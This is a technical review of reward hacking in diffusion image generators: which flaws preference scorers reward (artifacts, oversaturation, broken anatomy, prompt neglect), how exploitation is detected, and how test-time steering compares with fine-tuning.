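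Picking the highest-scoring of 50 unsteered images can favor flawed images while staying close to the base model's distribution. The selected image is still a sample from the base model, generated from randomly drawn noise. Selection makes no image more than 50 times as probable as before, so the KL divergence from the base model is at most log 50, or 3.9 nats. But if 1 in 100 of the base model's images has a flaw that makes it outscore all images without the flaw, about 40% of the selected images will have that flaw.

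## Which flaws the scorers reward, and how exploitation is detected

Images that the scorers overrate usually have one of four faults: artifacts in the fine texture, exaggerated style, broken structure or neglect of the prompt. Papers often call all four reward hacking, but the faults probably have different causes, and a check that catches one can miss the others. Measuring distance from the base model does not identify what is wrong with an image.

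### Pixel-level artifacts

These are faults in fine texture, such as a faint repeating grid, or hair and foliage with more detail than the scene could contain. In *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), BrushNet, an inpainting model that fills in missing parts of a picture, produced overly intricate detail after training on HPSv2's choices.

The likely cause is that an optimizer is free to change fine details late in denoising. The early steps settle the composition, and the last ones add texture and colour. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the generator FLUX.1-dev on a scorer and found that reward hacking occurred mainly in the late steps. Guidance has the same weakness, because the scorer's gradient is barely damped near the end of sampling, and the scorer's training pairs barely constrain how the score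 responds to small changes in texture and colour.

A grid could come from the way CLIP processes an image. The CLIP models behind most scorers shrink the image to 224 pixels across, cut it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and apply the same weights to every patch. A pattern that raises the score in one patch may therefore raise it in many. In a 512-pixel image, the pattern would repeat every 32 pixels. This mechanism is plausible, but the studies discussed here do not test it.

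Images can also have too little texture. Shen and colleagues cite earlier findings that common scorers favour smooth images with little detail, so checking only for excess detail would miss this flaw.

### Exaggerated style

The objects in these images may be correct, but the colours, contrast or background are overdone. The best-documented case is HPSv2. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a training run on FLUX.1-dev in which the HPSv2 score kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated at around step 160. With UnifiedReward as the scorer, the images drifted towards an unnatural dark style. Shen and colleagues associate HPSv2 with reddish tones, PickScore with purple images and ImageReward with overexposed areas.

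*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly about language models, offers a general explanation. A scorer has to compress many human criteria into one number, and that number still reflects simple traits that went along with approval in the training data, such as high-contrast artifacts in images. Strong optimization then amplifies these traits because they are easier to produce than real quality.

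A scorer can exaggerate a reasonable preference. Suppose that in the training pairs, an image that is one unit more saturated than its rival wins 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a scorer that is linear in saturation fits this by adding log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points per unit. For an image five units more saturated than its rival, it adds about 2 points and predicts that 88% of people would prefer it. If no training pair differed by five units, nothing corrected that prediction.

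The direction of the exaggeration depends on the scorer. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared nine scorers on two inpainting models. For each prompt, a scorer picked the best and worst of several candidate images, and the model learned to make images more like the best one. HPSv2 favoured bright light, complex compositions and vivid colours, while PickScore favoured dim light, simple compositions and muted colours. The paper traced this difference to the scorers' training data.

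PickScore's result is surprising because Pick-a-Pic users usually preferred images made with strong classifier-free guidance, which tends to produce saturated colours. From that bias alone, we would have expected the opposite drift. Evidently, knowing one bias in a dataset is not enough to predict what a scorer trained on it will reward.

Whether a bias is harmful also depends on the generator. The table gives GPT-4's average rating of the inpainted images on BrushBench, one of the team's two benchmarks.

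| Inpainting model | Before training | Trained on HPSv2's choices | Trained on PickScore's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | 79.4 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | 83.9 | 84.7 | 84.2 |

BrushNet's images are already vivid. PickScore scores muted images higher, which corrects this, while HPSv2 pushes the images to be even more vivid. HPSv2 did slightly better on FLUX.1 Fill, which makes plainer images. A drift seen on one generator may therefore be harmless, or even useful, on another.

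### Broken structure

Structural faults include duplicated limbs, merged objects and impossible shapes. Hong and colleagues show distorted tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. An image with these faults can still have attractive colours and contain everything in the prompt.

Low resolution is one likely reason scorers miss extra fingers. When a scorer shrinks a 1,024-pixel image to 224 pixels, a hand 60 pixels wide becomes 13 pixels wide, which is less than one patch, so an extra finger barely shows. Training is another likely reason, because CLIP learned to match images with captions, and a hand with six fingers still matches the word "hand". Preference data could correct this, but the two images in a pair usually differ in many ways at once, so a choice seldom shows that the fingers decided it.

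Optimization can produce broken limbs even if, unlike an exaggerated style, they don't raise the score. If the scorer doesn't detect the fault, a change that improves the colours can raise the score even though it damages the anatomy.

### Neglect of the prompt

The example in *MIRA* starts from the prompt "generate an image of a fly". Direct Noise Optimization raised the LAION aesthetic score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and produced an attractive image that did not show a fly. The predictor gave it a high score because it never receives the prompt. In the reward-tilted distribution for this prompt,

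p*(x | fly) ∝ p_base(x | fly) · exp(s(x)/β)

the word "fly" appears only in the base model's term. As β shrinks, the score outweighs that term, and nothing in the score favours keeping the insect. If the people who rated the predictor's training images liked insects less than other subjects, removing the fly would even raise the score.

A scorer that reads the prompt can make a similar mistake. CLIP-based preference models multiply image features f(x) by text features g(p) and sum the products. Let m be the average of g(p) over all prompts, and d(p) the difference between g(p) and m. The score is then, up to a constant factor,

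s(p, x) = f(x) · m + f(x) · d(p)

The first term doesn't depend on the prompt, so it acts as an aesthetic predictor inside the preference model. Training can easily strengthen it, because a general preference for certain looks helps predict choices under many prompts. If the first term is easier to increase than the second, the optimizer will neglect the prompt even though the scorer takes it as input.

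This might also explain a side effect of PickScore. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that generators fine-tuned on PickScore made more sexual or otherwise unsafe images than those fine-tuned on HPSv2, even for harmless prompts. It attributes the difference to the many unsafe prompts in Pick-a-Pic. A preference learned from those prompts could affect scores for harmless ones through the term that all prompts share.

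Newer scorers have not eliminated reward hacking. HPSv3 uses Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter multimodal language model, and 1.5 million annotated pairs. *HPSv3* (2025) claims that a well-designed scorer of this kind reduces reward hacking. But *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt asked for a black-and-white image and HPSv3 scored a colour image higher than a black-and-white one. A network trained on HPSv3 to choose the sampler's settings then learned to ignore small but important details in the prompt.

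### Training Janus-Pro on different scorers

Hong and colleagues trained the same generator on different scorers to compare the faults each one causes. They used the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, which produces an image as a sequence of tokens rather than by diffusion. They updated the model's weights with reinforcement learning over about 3,000 steps.

Three of the four training setups used a single scorer: HPS, the scorer published with HPSv2; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; or ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS with Grounding DINO. During training, the team also tracked the LAION aesthetic score, PickScore, UnifiedReward and several other measures.

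Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the measures of whether the right objects appeared and matched the prompt. The images had vivid backgrounds, striking colours and too much saturation. After about 1,200 steps, the measures began to collapse. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM made the images match their prompts better, but they became simple, centred on the requested objects and less varied, and their HPS and aesthetic scores fell. PickScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any of the four runs.

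Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours were still oversaturated because training continued to favour improvements in HPS. Distorted and duplicated objects appeared in all four setups, which suggests that none of these scorers penalized them reliably.

The next table gives GPT-4o's ratings on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge. For example, a prompt for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce mooncakes. The last row for each size includes ArtifactReward, the scorer Hong and colleagues built to detect malformed images.

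| Janus-Pro | Training | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | none | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1 billion | HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1 billion | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| 7 billion | none | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7 billion | HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| 7 billion | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

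With the larger model, HPS training made the images more attractive but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt, the pattern expected from reward hacking. With the smaller model, all three ratings rose. The smaller model started much worse, so even a flawed scorer could bring real improvements, as ReNO's scorers did for SD-Turbo. GPT-4o may also have overlooked some of the faults that Hong and colleagues saw.

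### Can the scorers recognize a malformed image?

To test the scorers separately from the training, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of model-generated images. The images in each pair had the same prompt, and human annotators had labelled one as free of artifacts and the other as containing them. A scorer got one point if it gave the artifact-free image the higher score and half a point for a tie.

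| Scorer | Accuracy | Correct | Wrong | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |

Random guessing would get 101 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of 7. HPS is therefore no better than chance. The aesthetic predictor is more than two standard deviations below chance, so it seems to slightly favour the malformed images. In one published example, "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS scored the flawless image 0.227 and the malformed one 0.290. Two scorers designed to measure image quality, MANIQA and DeQA, got only 0.39 and 0.51.

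UnifiedReward gave the two images different scores in only 110 pairs, but it was right in 78% of those, nearly as often as ArtifactReward. Its main weakness is that it often gives both images the same score. An optimizer gets no signal from a tie, so a scorer like this rarely steers it towards or away from a malformed image.

When asked about artifacts, Qwen2.5-VL can answer yes or no, and ArtifactReward compares the probabilities of the two answers:

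score = p_no / (p_no + p_yes)

Hong and colleagues used a program to improve the question given to the model, without changing the model's weights. The program tried a question on labelled images, collected the mistakes, had a language model suggest better wordings, and kept the ones that predicted the labels best. The final version lists lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

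This took only about 200 labelled images, but Hong and colleagues do not describe a separate test set. If the program tuned the question on some of the images in the 202 pairs, the accuracy of 0.80 is an overestimate. The WISE results are better evidence that ArtifactReward helps, since a different model judged different images. Even at 0.80, the scorer gives a malformed image the higher score in about one pair in five, which an optimizer could exploit.

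### From training to guidance

The pair test measures only the scorers, so its results apply to guidance as much as to training. Optimizing for HPS by any method will not reliably keep limbs and objects intact. The drift during training transfers less well to guidance because it also depends on the generator and the learning algorithm.

*Pref-GRPO* describes one cause of exploitation in GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO generates a group of images for each prompt and divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of the group's scores. If two images score 0.300 and 0.301, the division turns this negligible difference into a large one, and the model learns from it as if it mattered. Guidance doesn't have this problem because it uses the gradient of the score without comparing images.

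Reinforcement learning uses only the score of a finished image, while guidance also uses the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the score. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that methods with direct access to the gradient are more prone to reward hacking. If so, guidance may produce more pixel-level artifacts than the Janus-Pro images show. Dou and colleagues showed that optimized noise can produce adversarial images, though they attacked an image classifier rather than a preference model.

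### Checking with a held-out scorer

The simplest automatic check is to optimize images for one scorer and track their scores on another. Tang and colleagues did this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the LAION aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore, using each as the target in turn and the other two as held-out scorers. When they optimized the aesthetic score without their noise regularizer, both HPSv2 and PickScore fell. With the regularizer, the aesthetic score rose about as fast, and the held-out scores did not fall.

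A fall like this is a useful warning because HPSv2 and PickScore, unlike the LAION predictor, take the prompt as input, so their scores can drop when the requested subject disappears. The absence of a fall is weaker evidence that the scorer isn't being exploited. *MIRA* found that people and GPT-4o often judged the results of aesthetic optimization unfavorably even with the regularizer, although those runs used more sampling steps and different prompts.

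A held-out scorer can miss a fault if it shares the target scorer's weakness. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) notes that HPSv2 and PickScore are fine-tuned from the same CLIP model. This makes them especially poor checks on each other.

Shared errors can make a small improvement look large. Suppose the target scorer A and the held-out scorer B each add up real quality q, a shared error c and an error of their own:

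A = q + c + a

B = q + c + b

If the four parts are independent Gaussians with variance 1 across the base model's images, tilting towards A at β = 1 raises q, c and a by one point each. A then rises by three points and B by two, although quality rises by only one. If the base model's images hardly differ in quality, so that q has a variance of 0.1, quality rises by 0.1 points and B by 1.1. The held-out score then looks like a clear success, although almost all of its rise comes from the shared error.

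Shen and colleagues' results on FLUX.1-dev look much like this. They fine-tuned the generator on HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2, using several methods. ReFL passes the scorer's gradient back to the generator's weights, and DanceGRPO uses reinforcement learning. SRPO, their own method, rewards the difference between an image's scores under desirable and undesirable keywords, such as a realistic photo and a computer rendering. Subtracting cancels the term f(x) · m that all prompts share. The last two columns give the percentage of images that human annotators rated excellent.

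| Method | HPSv2.1 (target) | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 0.665 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

With ReFL and DanceGRPO, both held-out scorers rose while human ratings fell. With SRPO, human ratings rose sharply, but HPSv2.1 and ImageReward hardly changed. A shared CLIP backbone can't be the only reason the scorers make similar mistakes, since ImageReward is built on BLIP. ImageReward and HPSv2 both used prompts from DiffusionDB and images from early versions of Stable Diffusion, so they may have learned these mistakes from their data.

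GenEval scores, which are based on an object detector, fell sharply with DanceGRPO and slightly with ReFL and SRPO. They were therefore a better warning sign than the preference models' scores in this case, but they would not have shown that SRPO was the best method.

### Looking at individual images

Average scores can hide failures that are offset by gains elsewhere. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares each optimized image with its unoptimized counterpart on several scorers. The joint domination rate is the share of images that improve on every scorer, and the joint collapse rate is the share that get worse on every scorer.

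One study trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on HPS and then scored its images with HPS, CLIPScore and two newer scorers called ICT and HP. The average CLIPScore rose from 0.337 to 0.350, yet only 37% of the images had a higher CLIPScore than their counterparts. HPS rose for 88% of the images, but just 8% improved on all four scorers. That is little more than the 6% or so expected if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others.

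The joint rates still depend on which scorers are included. If no scorer penalizes extra fingers, an image with an extra finger can count as a joint improvement. When scorers disagree, someone has to look at the images to determine which scorer is wrong.

### CLIPScore and distance from the base model

CLIPScore is useful when the likely failure is easy to name. In Tang and colleagues' brightness experiments, CLIPScore fell when a black rabbit turned white and no longer matched "black rabbit". It is much less suited to finding a distorted racket, because the object still looks like a racket.

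CLIPScore can also rise while images get worse. When Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on CLIPScore alone, CLIPScore had risen by 7.3% after 400 steps, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. CLIPScore was the target in that experiment, but optimizing for another CLIP-based scorer might produce features that raise both that scorer's output and CLIPScore.

Distance measures compare a set of optimized images with ordinary images from the base model. They can reveal a change that nobody thought to test for, such as a new colour cast, but not whether the change is an improvement. If people greatly prefer a new style, as they did with SRPO, the better images should also be some distance from the old ones. Because these measures compare whole sets, they also don't identify the individual images that failed.

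### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can check an image for a named fault and describe what it finds. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* used Google's Gemini as a second judge. For most of the sampler settings trained on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, the new images won more often under HPSv3 but less often under Gemini. This disagreement indicated a problem that the rising HPSv3 score did not show.

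Ba and colleagues used such a judge to stop exploitation during training. They collected early, mild failures caused by each scorer and had a vision-language model summarize the signs. The judge then checked new images against this summary at regular intervals. On 200 samples, GPT-4o agreed with human experts' labels 90.5% of the time, Qwen3-VL-32B 87.5% and GLM-4.5V 84.0%. Each GPT-4o check cost 1.5 cents.

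These judges were told what to look for, so their accuracy on an unfamiliar fault could be lower. Agreement of 90.5% also leaves 19 mistakes in 200 samples, and the figure alone doesn't distinguish missed failures from false alarms. The wording of the question can also change the result. Qwen2.5-VL detected artifacts more reliably after Hong and colleagues optimized the question, and *MIRA* instructed GPT-4o to avoid oversaturated images.

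A judge is also no longer an independent check once it is part of the objective. After training on ArtifactReward, for example, a higher ArtifactReward score could mean that the images have fewer artifacts or that the generator has found a new way to make the judge answer "no".

### Human comparison

Human judgement is the most direct check because it is what the scorers are meant to predict. But if people are asked only which image they prefer, attractive colours can outweigh a malformed hand. Shen and colleagues therefore had annotators rate realism, detail, aesthetic quality and fidelity to the prompt separately, on a four-level scale. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part, and five annotators rated the images for each of 500 prompts.

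The separate ratings showed that DanceGRPO harmed realism most. The share of images rated excellent for realism fell from 8.2% to 5.3%, while the share rated excellent for aesthetic quality fell only from 9.8% to 8.5%. A single question about overall preference would have shown a decline, but not that realism declined most.

Human studies are also too small to detect rare failures. Ba and colleagues had ten annotators compare images for 300 prompts, and their method beat plain Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo in 76% of comparisons. With 300 independent comparisons, the standard error of that result is about 2.5 percentage points. If the optimization ruined one image in a hundred, the win rate would change by at most one point. To find such failures, annotators would have to inspect many more images, or concentrate on those where the scorers disagree most.

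## How steering a frozen model compares with fine-tuning it on the same scorer

Stepwise guidance and noise optimization must be run again for every image. Reward fine-tuning changes the generator's weights once, after which generating an image takes no longer than it did before. Fine-tuning can exploit the same mistakes in the same scorers, but the learned exploit then becomes part of the model.

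### Training with and without the scorer's gradient

ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp fine-tune a generator with the scorer's gradient. Each method generates an image from random noise, scores it and backpropagates, as in noise optimization, but updates the weights θ instead of the noise. It repeats this with many prompts and noise vectors, so the average score rises.

To save memory and avoid unstable gradients, these methods often backpropagate through only part of the sampling chain. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, runs the sampler to a randomly chosen late step, predicts the finished image directly from there, and backpropagates through only that prediction. DRaFT-LV, a variant of DRaFT that needs less compute, backpropagates through only the last denoising step.

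DDPO and DPOK use policy gradients, a technique from reinforcement learning that needs only the value of the score. They treat each denoising step as a random choice. An SDE sampler draws x_{t−1} from a Gaussian distribution whose mean μ_θ comes from the network, so the program can calculate the probability density of every choice it made. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, build on DDPO and give the gradient of the average score J as

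∇_θ J = E[s(p, x₀) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, p)]

The log density of one step is −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ‖² / 2σ_t² plus a constant, where σ_t is the standard deviation of the noise in that step. Its gradient pulls the predicted mean towards the latent that the sampler drew, with a strength set by the score. Before the update, the program subtracts the average score and divides by the spread, so the mean moves towards draws that led to above-average images and away from draws that led to below-average ones. Because the update doesn't require differentiating the scorer, the score can be any number, such as the image's JPEG file size.

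In each training iteration, Zhang and colleagues generated 2,048 images and updated the weights on five randomly chosen denoising steps. A clipping rule removed any benefit from changing a step's probability density by more than 0.01% per iteration, which kept the new generator close to the one that made the images.

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, brought policy gradients to flow-matching generators. Policy gradients need random sampling, but these generators normally follow a deterministic ODE, so training uses an SDE with the same distribution at each time. Both methods compare scores within a group of images, as GRPO does.

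### What each method can reach

Fine-tuning and noise optimization can start from the same function M_θ, but they maximize over different things:

fine-tuning: max over θ of E_{p,z}[s(p, M_θ(z, p))]

noise optimization: max over z of s(p, M_θ(z, p))

The expectation in the fine-tuning problem is over training prompts p and random noise z. Noise optimization keeps the prompt and the weights fixed.

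Noise optimization adjusts the noise vector for one image, so it can find a solution that suits a single prompt and composition. Fine-tuning has to find one set of weights that works for every prompt and noise vector. Noise optimization can also switch to a new scorer immediately, while fine-tuning needs a new training run.

A fine-tuned model, however, can make images that the original model wouldn't produce from any noise vector. In Tang and colleagues' example of points on a horizontal line, noise optimization can't lift the points, but fine-tuning could raise the whole line. This is useful if the generator lacks something people want, but harmful if the scorer overrates something the base model could never make.

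The earlier two-dimensional example, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 and the score x₁ + 5x₂, shows another difference. Suppose fine-tuning can add one learned shift (a, b) to every point. The average score rises by a + 5b, so gradient ascent moves the shift along (1, 5), mostly in the direction where the base model hardly varies. Noise optimization moved the points along (1, 0.05). When both raise the average score by 1.25, fine-tuning ends up 2.9 nats from the base model and noise optimization ends up 0.625 nats from it.

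A KL penalty removes this difference. The divergence caused by the shift is ½(a² + 100b²), and maximizing

a + 5b − (β/2)(a² + 100b²)

gives a = 1/β and b = 0.05/β, which is the direction (1, 0.05) again. In this example, the frozen generator gives noise optimization the same damping that fine-tuning can get only from a penalty. Real networks are messier, because a change to the weights rarely shifts every image in the same way, but the example gives one reason to expect unpenalized fine-tuning to drift further for the same gain.

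### Scores and costs on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Tang and colleagues compared DNO with DDPO and AlignProp on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The times are for one A800 graphics card, and the fine-tuning times are estimates.

| Method | Time | LAION aesthetic score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 2 seconds per image | 5.367 | 0.278 |
| DDPO | 56 hours of training | 7.180 | 0.287 |
| AlignProp | 12 hours of training | 8.940 | 0.330 |
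| DNO with regularizer | 3 minutes per image | 7.202 | 0.303 |
| DNO with regularizer | 5 minutes per image | 8.587 | 0.324 |

Which method is faster depends on how many images the user wants. In the 12 hours AlignProp takes to fine-tune a model, steering a frozen one could produce 144 images at 5 minutes each. Anyone who needs more than that with the same scorer saves time by fine-tuning, and gets slightly higher scores as well. DNO matches DDPO's aesthetic score in 3 minutes per image, so it could produce 1,120 images in the 56 hours DDPO takes. Noise optimization also needs less memory. It runs on a single GPU, while Tang and colleagues say fine-tuning usually requires four to eight advanced ones.

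Fine-tuning for general use can take much longer than 12 hours on one card. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on about 1.5 million prompts, and their policy-gradient run took 12.1 hours on 128 A100 cards. That equals about 1,550 hours on one card, enough time to make some 18,600 images by steering a frozen model at 5 minutes each.

The scores in the table are not strictly comparable. Tang and colleagues ran DNO themselves but took the DDPO and AlignProp results from the papers that introduced those methods, so the prompts and settings may differ. The numbers come from the 2024 version of their paper. They claimed both state-of-the-art scores and high image quality in that version's abstract, but only the scores in the abstract of the version published in 2025.

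High aesthetic scores are also hard to interpret. People rated the LAION predictor's training images from 1 to 10, but the predictor is a linear model, so its scores have no upper limit. Between the third and fifth minutes, DNO's average score rose by about 0.7 points per minute. At that rate, it would pass 10, the highest rating a person could give, after two more minutes.

DNO raised the PickScore from 21.11 to 25.13 in 5 minutes. If these numbers are in the units of PickScore's training loss, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the optimized images a predicted win rate of 98% over the starting images. Tang and colleagues did not test this prediction with human judges.

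### Whether freezing the generator helps

ReNO predicts that a frozen generator with typical noise will resist reward hacking during noise optimization, but MIRA reports hacking even with DNO's regularizer.

The ReNO and MIRA results can both be right, because the two experiments differ greatly in how hard they optimized. ReNO made a short run of limited updates to one noise vector, while the MIRA team's tests of DNO changed the noise at every denoising step and optimized a single aesthetic predictor's score much further. Neither comparison isolates the effect of freezing the weights, because that would require fine-tuning the same generator on the same scorers.

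Moderate fine-tuning can also produce images that people prefer. Raters chose images from Zhang and colleagues' policy-gradient training over those from plain Stable Diffusion 2 in 80.3% of cases. This is close to ReNO's 77% on SD-Turbo, although the generators, prompts and raters differed.

Researchers also disagree about which approach optimizes too much. *HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) argues that steering tends to optimize the score too little, because the guidance comes from outside the generator's learned dynamics, while fine-tuning tends to optimize it too much. The later *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, 2026) argues that steering by the score alone optimizes too much, because it lacks the KL constraint used in training. Steering can do either on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Loss-guided diffusion failed to raise the LAION score in Tang and colleagues' test,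 while DNO raised it above DDPO's. How far a method raises the score depends on its gradient, step size and running time, so neither tendency is inherent to steering.

### Whether access to gradients causes hacking

Zhang and colleagues hypothesized that direct access to the scorer's gradient encourages reward hacking in ReFL and DRaFT. If they are right, stepwise guidance and noise optimization have the same weakness, since most versions of both use that gradient.

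The evidence comes from a comparison of five ways of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with the same prompts. Two of the methods are simpler than policy gradients. Reward-weighted training uses images from the base model and gives higher-scoring ones more weight in the usual denoising loss. RAFT repeatedly trains the generator on the highest-scoring images from its latest version. Human raters compared the results on 400 prompts, with five raters for each comparison. The scores below are for DiffusionDB prompts that Zhang and colleagues excluded from training.

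| Training method | Uses the scorer's gradient | ImageReward (target) | LAION aesthetic score | Rank by human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| Policy gradient | no | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted | no | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | no | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward score but ranked fourth in human preference. It was also the most strongly optimized, so its low rank doesn't show that the reward gradient was the cause. DRaFT is a better comparison because its ImageReward score was almost the same as the policy-gradient model's. People preferred the policy-gradient model's images to DRaFT's, and DRaFT's aesthetic score was below the base model's. Zhang and colleagues saw excessive detail and high-frequency noise in images from both ReFL and DRaFT.

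The training methods also differed in other ways. DRaFT-LV trains on the last denoising step, which mainly determines fine texture, while the policy-gradient method trains on steps chosen at random from the whole run. DRaFT's high-frequency noise could therefore come from training on the last step rather than from using the scorer's gradient. The policy-gradient method also had two safeguards, a clipping rule and an added loss on ordinary training images. Those images came from a part of LAION's collection with predicted aesthetic ratings of at least 6, which may have helped the method's aesthetic score. RAFT, which doesn't use the scorer's gradient, came last because its training diverged.

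Later results make it less likely that the scorer's gradient is the main cause. Policy-gradient training, which does not use that gradient, also gave Janus-Pro oversaturated colours and duplicated objects. The closest comparison is Shen and colleagues' study of FLUX.1-dev, in which ReFL and DanceGRPO reached almost the same target score and both lowered human ratings. Their shares of excellent images differed by about three images in 500, and DanceGRPO did worse on GenEval.

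An optimizer can also reconstruct much of the gradient from score values. Tang and colleagues tested this by treating the LAION predictor as a black box. Their best method slightly changes the starting noise several times, generates an image from each version, and estimates the scorer's gradient at the original image x as

E[(s(x′) − s(x)) · (x′ − x)]

where x′ is the image from the changed noise. Differences that go with a higher score add up, while differences unrelated to the score tend to cancel. The program then backpropagates this estimate through the generator as usual. It raised the aesthetic score substantially, though it needed many more updates than DNO with the true gradient.

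A simpler version of the method, which added random noise directly to the finished image, did poorly on the aesthetic predictor. Tang and colleagues explain that the predictor works only on real images, and an image with added noise no longer counts as one. Estimating the gradient from generated images avoids this problem and limits the estimate to differences the generator can produce.

Using the scorer's gradient probably affects what kind of fault appears, and how soon. For a 512-pixel-square colour image, that gradient contains 786,432 numbers, one per colour value per pixel, whereas a policy-gradient method receives only one score per image. Random variation between images will rarely produce a precise pixel pattern that exploits the scorer, but it will easily make some images more saturated than others, and one score per image is enough to learn that the saturated ones score higher.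 This fits the high-frequency noise that Zhang and colleagues saw with ReFL and DRaFT and the garish colours that policy gradients produced elsewhere, but no experiment has yet isolated the effect.

### What remains after the optimization

The effects of exploiting a scorer's weakness last longer with fine-tuning, because it changes the generator itself. A generator fine-tuned to oversaturate portraits does so for every user, including those who don't know about the scorer. Noise optimization can also produce an oversaturated portrait, but the next image starts from a new random draw and the unchanged generator.

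Fine-tuning can also raise scores on prompts from outside the training collection. Zhang and colleagues trained on DiffusionDB prompts and tested on PartiPrompts, a separate collection of more than 1,600 difficult prompts. ReFL raised the ImageReward score by 1.12 on held-out DiffusionDB prompts and by 0.42 on PartiPrompts. The gains were 0.68 and 0.32 for the policy-gradient method, and 0.65 and 0.22 for DRaFT. The gains on PartiPrompts were therefore between a third and a half of those on DiffusionDB.

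Real skills can also carry over to objects that were not in the training set. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewarded images in which an object detector found both of the objects named in the prompt. They trained on 450 kinds of objects and kept 82 for testing. The average detection score rose from 0.094 to 0.221 for the training objects and from 0.102 to 0.231 for the held-out ones. Side effects spread in the same way. For instance, training on ImageReward made skin tones in images of people less evenly distributed, although the objective did not involve skin tone.

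The choice of training prompts probably matters for fine-tuning. The original DDPO experiments used at most 398 prompts, and one prompt set combined 45 common animals with three activities. DPOK trained a separate model for each prompt. A generator trained on so few prompts may behave unpredictably on others. Steering avoids this problem because it optimizes for the user's own prompt, but each user has to run the optimization again.

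Anyone can undo steering by turning it off. Fine-tuning is also reversible if the developer kept the old weights or stored the changes in an adapter, a small, removable set of added weights. Users who receive only the finished weights cannot undo the optimization or adjust its strength.

With both the old and the new weights, a user can even adjust the strength afterwards. Xie, Zhang and Gong start from the fact that a model trained to the optimum of the KL-penalized objective satisfies

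s(x)/β = log p_tuned(x) − log p_base(x) + constant

The fine-tuned and base models together contain the information in the score, so the scorer is not needed. In a flow-matching generator, the score corresponds at each denoising step to the fine-tuned model's predicted velocity minus the base model's. Adding w times this difference to the base model's velocity optimizes for the score less strongly than fine-tuning did if w is below 1, and more strongly if w is above 1.

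Their method, AlignGraft, adds the difference to another, larger generator from the same family:

v_new = v_large + w (v_tuned − v_base)

This requires two extra passes through the small networks at each step and leaves the large model's weights unchanged. Xie, Zhang and Gong report that it improves Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX on the rewards they measured. The derivation is not exact for a complete run, because the right correction depends on which finished images the large model is likely to produce from a noisy latent, while the small pair's correction is based on the images the small models are likely to produce.

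AlignGraft could also transfer exploits from one generator to another. The subtraction removes what the two small models share and keeps what training changed. If training made the small model oversaturate its images, the difference includes that oversaturation, and a w above 1 would exaggerate it. The large model would then oversaturate its images too, even though it was never exposed to the scorer that caused the problem.

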